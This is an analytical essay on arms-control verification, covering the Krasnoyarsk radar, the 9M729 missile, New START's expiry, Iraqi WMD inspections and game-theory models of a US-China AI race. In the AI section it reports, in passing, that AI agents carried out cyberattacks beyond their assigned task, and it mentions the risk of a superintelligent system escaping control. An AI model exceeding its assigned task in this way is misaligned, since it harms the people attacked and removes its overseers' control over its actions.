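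He also said that Gorbachev's government had needed four years to establish this, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw* (1989). Katayev's note shows that officials had reached the same conclusion within two years, so the confession contained another false statement, though nobody outside could have known it then. The purpose hidden by the cover story was less threatening than the Americans had suspected. Shevardnadze told Baker that the radar was an ordinary warning radar, built in the wrong place because that was cheaper and more convenient, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019).

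The admission removed an important obstacle to START, the long-range weapons treaty the two countries signed in July 1991. Admitting the violation did the Soviet Union surprisingly little harm. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1989) expressed astonishment at how calmly Americans took the news that Moscow had lied for six years. In Schweitzer's experiment, an apology from a liar achieved almost nothing, but Shevardnadze's followed two years of other concessions and came with a promise to demolish the radar, which satellites could confirm.

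### The 9M729 dispute

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. After that, each side had to rely on its own satellites and other means of monitoring, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. In 2013 the Obama administration privately accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and the State Department repeated the charge in every annual compliance report from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

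Russia first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After they identified it in 2017 as the 9M729, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to American intelligence, Russia exploited this rule by testing the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then testing the same missile to shorter distances from a truck, so that neither test looked illegal by itself. In January 2019 Russia showed journalists and foreign officers the missile's canister and launcher, but they could not determine the missile's range from a stationary display.

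Russia, in turn, said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, that target rockets used in American tests were banned missiles under another name, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States rejected all three accusations. The first accusation looked more plausible after August 2019, when the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based launcher of the same family, 16 days after leaving the treaty.

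The old inspections would probably not have settled the dispute over the 9M729, since they covered listed bases and the gate at Votkinsk, and a company in another city had designed the new missile. The two sides had a commission for disputes, which discussed the missile in 2016 and 2017 without result. Washington kept much of its evidence secret to protect its sources, which made it harder to convince its allies. NATO formally backed the charge only in December 2018.

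By then Russia had deployed the missile, and American protests and sanctions had changed nothing. In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the United States could refuse a treaty that Gorbachev badly wanted, but it had nothing comparable to withhold from Vladimir Putin, who had complained since 2007 that Russia's neighbours could build missiles that Russia could not. The treaty was also becoming less useful to the United States, because China had never joined and most of its land-based missiles were in the banned range. The United States suspended the treaty in February 2019, Russia followed, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August.

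Russia said afterwards that it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but it dropped this promise in August 2025. That October, Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine. A Ukrainian military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, this would confirm the American accusation six years after the treaty ended.

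### The end of New START

New START, in force since 2011, was the one treaty still limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It needed inspectors more than the INF Treaty had, because satellite images can show how many missile silos there are but not how many warheads are on each missile.

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to The Republic, he said Russia could not let Americans into its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped sending data but promised to keep to the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes American officials' assessment that Russia was "probably close" to the warhead limit in 2024 and "may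 have exceeded" it by a small number at times.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired. The arrangement would have had no verification, much like the testing moratorium of 1958. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Trump called it a bad deal that was being "grossly violated". Thomas DiNanno argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, given China's build-up. But Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could race ahead by adding warheads to its existing missiles if Washington ignored Putin's offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

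The week New START ended, American and Russian negotiators meeting in the United Arab Emirates agreed to start new talks quickly and to restore contacts between their armed forces (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

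Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no talks on limiting weapons. China still refuses to join such talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

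## Iraq after 1991: disarmament that was not believed

Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, but they overestimated Iraq's arsenal. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq had destroyed twelve years earlier. Iraq had lied about the weapons so often that hardly anyone believed they were gone.

### Declarations and secret destruction

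Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. In April 1991 the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN body, UNSCOM, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check this, and their inspectors could go anywhere. Once Iraq had complied, the Council could lift the trade sanctions it had imposed after the invasion, but the resolution did not oblige it to.

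President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, planned the response. According to Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist who has studied captured Iraqi records and officials' private papers, the weapons scientists advised Kamel to declare everything, because nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Kamel chose to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. Within months inspectors had photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away equipment useful only for making nuclear weapons. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, offered the Iraqis a way out by suggesting that they had misread the resolution. They told him that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, then admitted to one a few days later. American officials came to call this pattern "cheat and retreat".

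In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed thousands of chemical weapons and some biological ones that inspectors had not found, by burning them, blowing them up or pouring their contents into the ground. It also destroyed most of the records that could have proved this, according to a CIA review quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025). Iraqi officials later said they had feared an attack if they admitted to still more weapons. When they began to reveal the destruction in 1992, inspectors could no longer establish how many weapons Iraq had once had, so they could not tell whether it had destroyed them all. After his capture in 2003, Saddam conceded that destroying the weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

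### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a problem Iraq had made for itself. Every new admission exposed an earlier lie and made it less likely that sanctions would be lifted, but continued denial also kept them in place. Some of the secrets were also crimes, such as testing biological weapons on political prisoners, and senior officials spoke among themselves of the Nuremberg trials.

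In early 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence of its biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, who handled much of Iraq's diplomacy, wanted to admit to it and end the matter. Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden the biological weapons in its declarations about chemical ones, so an admission would reopen every file. They settled on a compromise that convinced nobody. In July Iraq said it had produced large amounts of biological agents but had never put them into weapons.

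On 7 August Kamel fled to Jordan after quarrelling with the ruling family. There he told inspectors about biological warheads and a rushed attempt to build a nuclear bomb in 1990. Iraqi officials did not know how much he would reveal, so they packed boxes of hidden documents into a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. In a later review, the CIA judged that this was a genuine attempt to disclose the truth while saving face, and that major concealment had ended in 1995.

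At the time, the documents had the opposite effect, because they proved that Iraq had hidden a great deal for four years. Kamel had also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but this claim carried much less weight. US Vice President Dick Cheney later cited the episode as proof that defectors often reveal more than inspectors do.

### Whether full compliance would have paid

Iraq's leaders also doubted that honesty would end the sanctions. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on these weapons. In October 1998 Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official American policy. Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM, later said that his strategy depended on a credible promise to lift the sanctions, which would have been too politically damaging for American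 leaders. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He ended cooperation in August 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. In one recorded meeting he told colleagues, "We have nothing; not even one screw," and complained that even they might suspect him of hiding weapons.

Pauly calls this an assurance dilemma, in which a threat gives its target no reason to comply if the target expects punishment either way. This explains 1998 well, but it explains the early 1990s less well. France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance by easing the sanctions, and Iraq kept making concessions for years in the hope of relief. American officials also had some reason to fear what Saddam would do once the sanctions were gone.

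### The inspections of 2002–03 and the search after the invasion

In November 2002 the Security Council demanded a new declaration and sent inspectors back, with Blix now leading UNSCOM's successor. The inspectors found no active weapons programme, only missiles that could fly about 30 kilometres beyond the permitted range. Iraq gave them more access than before, but its caution made it look guilty. Its officials removed facts they had declared years earlier, in case someone read them as violations. They also ordered staff never to mention nerve gas in any communication, which foreign governments took for concealment. The official in charge of dealing with the inspectors spent hours pleading with his staff to cooperate, but some refused. A few people had hidden centrifuge designs in their gardens, in some cases hoping to profit from them later. According to Braut-Hegghammer, some of Saddam's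 senior officials did not believe him when he said that Iraq had no weapons.

In early 2003 the Iraqis proposed ways to settle the remaining questions about what they had destroyed. Blix thought these could have worked within months, but the invasion began on 20 March.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the group's final report, Iraq had lost essentially all its banned weapons capability in 1991. Saddam wanted to rebuild it after the sanctions ended, but he had no written plan and no staff working on one. The group also found designs for missiles with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres, none of which had gone into production. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, warned in its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) that Saddam often let his officials guess what he wanted.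 Investigators were therefore unlikely to find written orders from him, which also makes his intention to rebuild hard to document.

The Survey Group named Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, as Saddam's main reason for wanting the weapons again. UN inspectors had suggested as early as 1992 that Iraq did not want Iran to see it disarmed and weak. After the invasion, this grew into a popular theory that Saddam had deliberately left others unsure whether Iraq had the weapons, which one Iraqi general called "deterrence by doubt". War on the Rocks calls this theory too neat, and Pauly found no new evidence for it. The theory also fits badly with Iraq's constant denials, in public and private, that it had any such weapons.

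Saddam told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept the inspectors out. He thought inspections would show Iran where to strike. He may have been trying to improve his reputation as a strategist, but this is a more plausible fear, and it could explain why he resisted inspections even if he was not bluffing.

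### Why finding nothing did not reassure

An illustrative calculation shows why clean inspections changed so few minds. Suppose inspectors would find nothing half the time if Iraq were hiding weapons, and every time if it were not. Someone who starts out 90 percent sure that Iraq is hiding weapons can imagine 100 such countries, 90 with hidden weapons and ten without. Inspectors would find nothing in 45 of the 90 and in all ten of the others. Of the 55 countries with clean inspections, 45 would still be hiding weapons, so this person would remain 82 percent sure. For someone who starts at 30 percent, the same result leaves 15 countries with weapons and 70 without, so suspicion falls to 18 percent.

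Both observers have reasoned correctly from the same evidence and halved the odds that Iraq was guilty. The more suspicious observer started from much higher odds because Iraq had already deceived inspectors several times.

Past deceit also makes each clean inspection less informative. In a 2006 review of its own mistakes, quoted by Time, the CIA acknowledged that analysts give great weight to knowing that a party is an effective deceiver. An observer who thinks Iraq is very good at hiding weapons might expect inspectors to find nothing 90 percent of the time even if they exist. The table compares the two assumptions, treating inspections as independent.

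| Suspicion beforehand | Chance of finding nothing if weapons are hidden | Suspicion after one clean inspection | Suspicion after eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 89% | 79% |
| 30% | 50% | 18% | less than 1% |
| 30% | 90% | 28% | 16% |

Repeated clean inspections would eventually reassure a suspicious observer about an ordinary opponent, but eight of them barely reduce suspicion of a state with a reputation for skilled concealment. American intelligence agencies were close to this position in 2002. They had little direct evidence of weapons programmes, but they expected little because Iraq had hidden things so well before.

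No search can remove all suspicion. Iraq is slightly larger than California, and a biological weapons laboratory can fit in a house. The British Iraq Inquiry noted that the Survey Group, after more than a year of searching an occupied country, still left open a small possibility that weapons remained. From 2004 to 2011 American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions left over from the 1980s. They were not a sign of an active programme, but if inspectors had found them in 2002, few people would have accepted that Iraq had lost track of them. According to a Duck of Minerva blog summary of Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's work, the main motive for the invasion was suspicion, even without certainty, that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons.

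### The transparency-security trade-off

Protecting Saddam from assassination gave Iraq another reason to obstruct inspectors, unrelated to hidden weapons. The security service that guarded him had also concealed the weapons programmes. To confirm that the concealment had stopped, inspectors needed to question its staff and search its offices and the presidential palaces, which could show them how to reach him. The United States was helping his opponents plot coups at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these offices and palaces.

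In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a general theory on this problem. They argue that fear of cheating alone cannot explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, because a state could always prove its honesty by opening its territory to inspectors. States avoid doing so, they argue, because of the transparency-security trade-off: the monitoring side may prefer to use what it learns to attack or outbuild the other.

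In their model, one state could arm and another watches it. As an illustration that ignores the discounting of future payoffs, suppose an agreement would save the two states a combined 10 units, all of which could go to reward the state that holds back. One secret attempt to arm uses 1 unit and has a 20 percent chance of success. Success is worth 40 units more than being punished, so an attempt brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 40 − 1, or 7. The cheating state loses its reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become visible, or if it fails and the other side detects it. If the chance of detection is *t*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*). This reaches 7 when *t* is about 0.63, the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating.

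Now suppose that monitoring above 0.5 would reveal so much that the watching state would do better to attack. Since an agreement needs monitoring of at least 0.63, no level is both sufficient and safe, and the two states arm or fight. If a less revealing method raised the safe limit to 0.7, any level between 0.63 and 0.7 would support an agreement.

The theory implies that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a violation at once and could respond as well as it could have without an agreement.

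Coe and Vaynman test the theory in Iraq and in two other settings. Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit large warships because spies and reporters could watch them being built for years. They could not agree to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and American officials did not want Japan to learn about the defences of the Philippines. During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree to freeze their nuclear missiles in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in 1972, after satellites had made both sides' silos visible. They accepted inspectors in 1987 only after replacing the proposed "anytime, anywhere" visits with narrower ones.

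Military spending in these three settings makes up almost 40 percent of the world's total over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the spending it caused.

The theory fits the warships and the 1987 treaty better than it fits Iraq. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. But Kamel's first lies in 1991 protected weapons, and by 2002 American leaders may have wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found. In March 2003 President Bush said privately that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left.

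The records that Braut-Hegghammer studied show that in early 2002 Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers. Their main objections were that this would break non-proliferation treaties and expose former suppliers. They raised military secrecy only in connection with missiles.

The model also assumes an innocent state never sets off an alarm. Coe and Vaynman say occasional false alarms would not change their results much, but false alarms were frequent in Iraq. In early 2003 officials had to answer false American and British charges about aluminium tubes, magnets and uranium imports.

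### Monitoring that reveals less

Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help if the trade-off is the obstacle. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make it easier to check an agreement, but also easier to gather military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extended the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. Agreements are hardest to reach when the two uses look alike and the technology is spread widely through the economy and the armed forces, because inspectors then need to see a great deal and every site holds other secrets.

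In principle, a neutral inspectorate could avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. But UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, and the CIA used it to spy. Inspections could also exclude the most sensitive places. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but much less monitoring of military bases, where inspectors might have identified targets for air strikes.

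In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed an instrument that could confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. The owner secretly loads a set of detectors with the negative of the image that a real warhead would produce when neutrons pass through it. Inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on a known warhead and which to use on the one they are testing. If the two warheads match, each image cancels its negative and the inspectors see a uniform reading, but a fake leaves a visible pattern. Researchers later demonstrated the idea with metal cubes in place of warheads.

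Such a device checks only the objects a state presents, so it could not have shown that Iraq had no other weapons. Similarly, a device that checks declared AI chips could not show that a country has no hidden ones.

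## The AI race between the United States and China: what each side fears from slowing down

The United States and China are competing over AI systems that nobody has built yet, whereas the question about Iraq in 2003 was whether it already had banned weapons. Each government therefore has to guess what the technology will do as well as what its rival intends. Scholars who have modelled this race disagree about whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, mostly because they make different guesses about how dangerous advanced AI is and how much the winner would gain.

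### RAND's race with one winner

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) sets out a simple model built for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the harm from disasters such as loss of control over the system, its misuse to make weapons, or war.

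A country that accelerates alone raises its expected winnings by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, the race is an assurance game. Suppose winning pays 10, losing pays 2 and *x* is 0.2, which makes the gain 2.4. These are the payoffs to one country:

| | Disaster costs 1 | Disaster costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
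| Only this country accelerates | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Only the other accelerates | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is an assurance game. The trust required in the assurance game is the gain divided by the cost, which here is 2.4/4, or 60 percent. If the cost were 12, the required trust would be 20 percent.

The RAND researchers also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose each country keeps to the baseline until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. A country that accelerates first gets a head start only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it creates a risk of disaster no matter when AGI arrives. Even if the disaster lowers a country's payoff by only 1, and ignoring any profits before AGI, restraint is the better choice when the chance of AGI arriving before the rival responds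 is below 1/2.4, or about 42 percent. The countries therefore need to detect violations faster as AGI gets closer.

The model assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. It also treats restraint as slowing down, so someone still wins the race. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) began with a game in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but each side does best by sabotaging the other. Decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first all made the rivalry worse. Cooperation became possible only when Root added dangers that build up for both countries.

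### The case for not building superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider a stricter form of restraint, in which neither country builds superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They accept two assumptions that advocates of racing usually make: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race, for three reasons. A state about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack its rival's data centres first. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. And the few people in charge of the system could seize power at home.

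Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. (Their printed table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and restraint alone, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect verification could work.

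They also give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of an AI system if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds because that is the smaller risk. Verification that lowered the chance of China building to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

This is a good answer to people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage. However, the low trust requirement comes mainly from assigning joint restraint a value of 10, and a leader who would personally control the system may not see concentrated power as a drawback. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Babic and Wong (2026) see a stag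 hunt as well, but in theirs the reward for cooperating is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as escalation caused by one side overestimating the threat from the other. Both countries could want to prevent such mistakes even if superintelligence never arrives.

### How beliefs about danger and the lead change the game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from August 2026, calculates how dangerous AI has to be for an agreement to make sense. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it and keeps control, it gains *W* and the other loses the same amount. If the builder loses control, both sides suffer a catastrophe of size *D*. Building alone is worse than joint restraint if the chance of losing control is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent.

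The essay was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". The threshold is that high only for someone who thinks catastrophe would be at most as bad as winning would be good. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. One reader objected that a person who hopes AI will cure ageing might accept a much higher risk.

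Ash also worried about how bad it would be to lose to a rival that built the system in secret. The essay shows that a worse defeat cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does increase the trust needed. Suppose winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −9, the chance of losing control is 20 percent and the two sides are evenly matched. If losing the race is worth −1, a government should hold back when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is worth −5, it needs to be 71 percent sure. Fear of defeat is therefore a stronger reason to improve verification than to dismiss a treaty.

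The size of the lead matters in another way. A country that is very likely to win may prefer an open race to joint restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. These are the ranges for the leading country when catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good:

| Leader's chance of winning an open race | Leader prefers the race if the chance of losing control is | Prisoner's dilemma for the leader | Assurance game for the leader |
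|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | never | below 10% | above 10% |
| 70% | below 4% | 4–10% | above 10% |
| 90% | below 8% | 8–10% | above 10% |

In a deadlock, the country behind would prefer joint restraint, but the leader doesn't want an agreement, so better verification won't help. An article in Lawfare similarly concludes that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation could let both powers get the technology at about the same time.

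### People who see no trap

President Trump has often talked as if the United States will win the race safely. He has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

Many people in China doubt the danger, at least for now. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that American companies expect AI to start improving itself very quickly, perhaps soon. Chinese companies are working on the same thing, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they think it is a long way off. Officials in Beijing seem to agree, and worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, children's safety and social unrest. They see little reason to slow down for a crisis they don't expect soon, and Chinese companies are trying to speed up to catch up with their American rivals.

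Other sceptics doubt that winning the race would bring a large prize. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, rivals can keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. This view weakens the case for both racing and a treaty. In the RAND example, cutting the difference between winning and losing from 8 to 1 reduces the gain from accelerating alone to 0.3, so even a small shared danger would make restraint attractive. Restraint is hardest when rivals believe the prize is enormous and the danger is small.

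### The calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He worried that AI had begun to help build its successors, and he pointed to an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months.

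Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking coordination with other governments, including China's. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to let in evaluators too, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Amodei followed up in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

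The plan required that any slowdown not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and Amodei supported keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some critics saw the essay as marketing.

Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His adviser David Sacks told Fox News that China had already refused to slow down and that nobody could check a Chinese promise. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press.

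China has accused the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry". In October, *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, warned that the language of arms control could make the technological gap permanent, and that China would never give up its right to develop advanced technology. It also suggested that the two countries start by reporting incidents to each other and testing whether AI agents exceed their permissions. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also called for dialogue on AI.

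The American condition and the Chinese objection are hard to reconcile, because Amodei wants an agreement that keeps China behind and Chinese commentators suspect that this is the purpose of any agreement. The size of the American lead therefore matters, as does whether the United States could safely slow down alone.

### How far behind China is

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The lower figure draws on the research group Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so ChinaTalk thinks the true lead is about two months longer.

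ChinaTalk used work by the think tank IFP to estimate what China gains by following. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk prefers to call this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies also save money by copying methods Americans have already proved, and by buying training data months later at a fraction of the price. Some of the gain may also come from theft.

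The two calculations agree well, since 13 minus 6.5 months is close to Epoch's seven. But IFP had little evidence about how much distillation helps, and other estimates vary a lot. If the United States is two months further ahead than public releases show, ChinaTalk's headline figures should be about nine and 15 months.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. One way is to limit the compute that American companies use. Each further step in AI ability takes several times more compute, so giving up a large share costs less progress than one might expect. IFP's figures imply that each doubling is worth about 3.25 months, because 16 is four doublings. This is what they imply for the American lead, in months:

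| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone | Lead if drafting recovers half of it | Lead if drafting always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 times | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 times | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

Halving American compute would leave the United States ahead whether the benefit China gets from copying American advances stays fixed or shrinks as the gap closes. Cutting compute to a quarter could erase the lead if that benefit stays fixed. The benefit would probably shrink, since a country that has nearly caught up has less to copy, but nobody has measured this.

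Another way is for American companies to wait longer before releasing new models. An extra six months would also delay Chinese companies' chance to learn from those models, so the gap might stay about the same or grow. But the American companies would keep improving their models in private, so the wait wouldn't address AI that helps build its successors. ChinaTalk acknowledges that this isn't really pacing.

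Much of this argument depends on China continuing to follow. American companies are now trying to stop distillation, partly by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic has early evidence that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If such measures keep working, Chinese companies will fall further behind, but they will also stop slowing down when American companies do. The measures may not keep working, because resellers in China offer access through foreign servers and a model that writes code has to show the user the code and the actions it takes. Coding seems to be where China has copied most and is closest to catching up. AI also needs that skill to help build its successors, so America's average lead may overstate its lead in coding, which matters most.

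ChinaTalk doubts the claim that Chinese companies make up for having fewer chips by using them more cleverly. It argues that companies with more compute can run more experiments, and that Chinese discoveries also spread to American companies.

Amodei hoped that slowing down would give safety researchers an extra year or two. With a lead of only six or seven months, the United States probably couldn't take that much time unless Chinese progress slowed too.

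### Permanent second place

Unilateral slowing also does nothing to make China want an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argued that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", a form of trade pressure, to get a deal that binds both countries.

A version of the RAND model shows why both parts of this argument are plausible. Suppose again that winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2 and each side loses 1 in expected disasters if they race. If China has a 25 percent chance of winning an open race, the race is worth 3 to it. An agreement that avoids those disasters but freezes its chance at 10 percent is worth 2.8, so China refuses. Trade pressure would change its decision if it lowered the value of refusing by more than 0.2. So would an agreement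 that left China a 15 percent chance, which would be worth 3.2.

Pressure works only if the target believes that complying will end it, which Iraq's leaders doubted in the 1990s. China has similar grounds for doubt if American officials also want to keep China behind as an end in itself. *Global Times* predicted that further restrictions would make China build up its own technology and defences, and that Washington would see this as a new threat. China could also respond with its own trade restrictions. A threat would probably work better alongside an offer that let China narrow the gap in some areas, but this would conflict with Amodei's condition.

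### Fear of future power

Even under an agreement that treated both sides equally, verification could show that neither country is training a forbidden model this year, but not what a government would do with a decisive advantage it gained later. A country that expects to be helpless against its rival by then has a reason to act now, even if the rival is honest today.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make a believable promise not to use such an advantage to destroy other countries' independence, which they call "trampling". They identify two reasons why good behaviour now is weak evidence of restraint later. The first, the power shift problem, is that a country that AI had made enormously rich and strong would have much less to fear from punishment. A fine that would hurt today might then be trivial. The second, the type shift problem,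 is that intentions can change. A president who sincerely promises restraint may be out of office when the advantage arrives, or may be tempted by power that no president has had before.

A government can try to overcome these doubts with costly signals. Patell and Guest sort them by when the government pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later:

| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Problem |
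|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | A damaged reputation may matter little to a dominant state |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad | An aggressive state would pay too |
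| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Handing assets to a third party, which returns them only if it keeps its promise | The assets may be worth too little, or the state may take them back by force |

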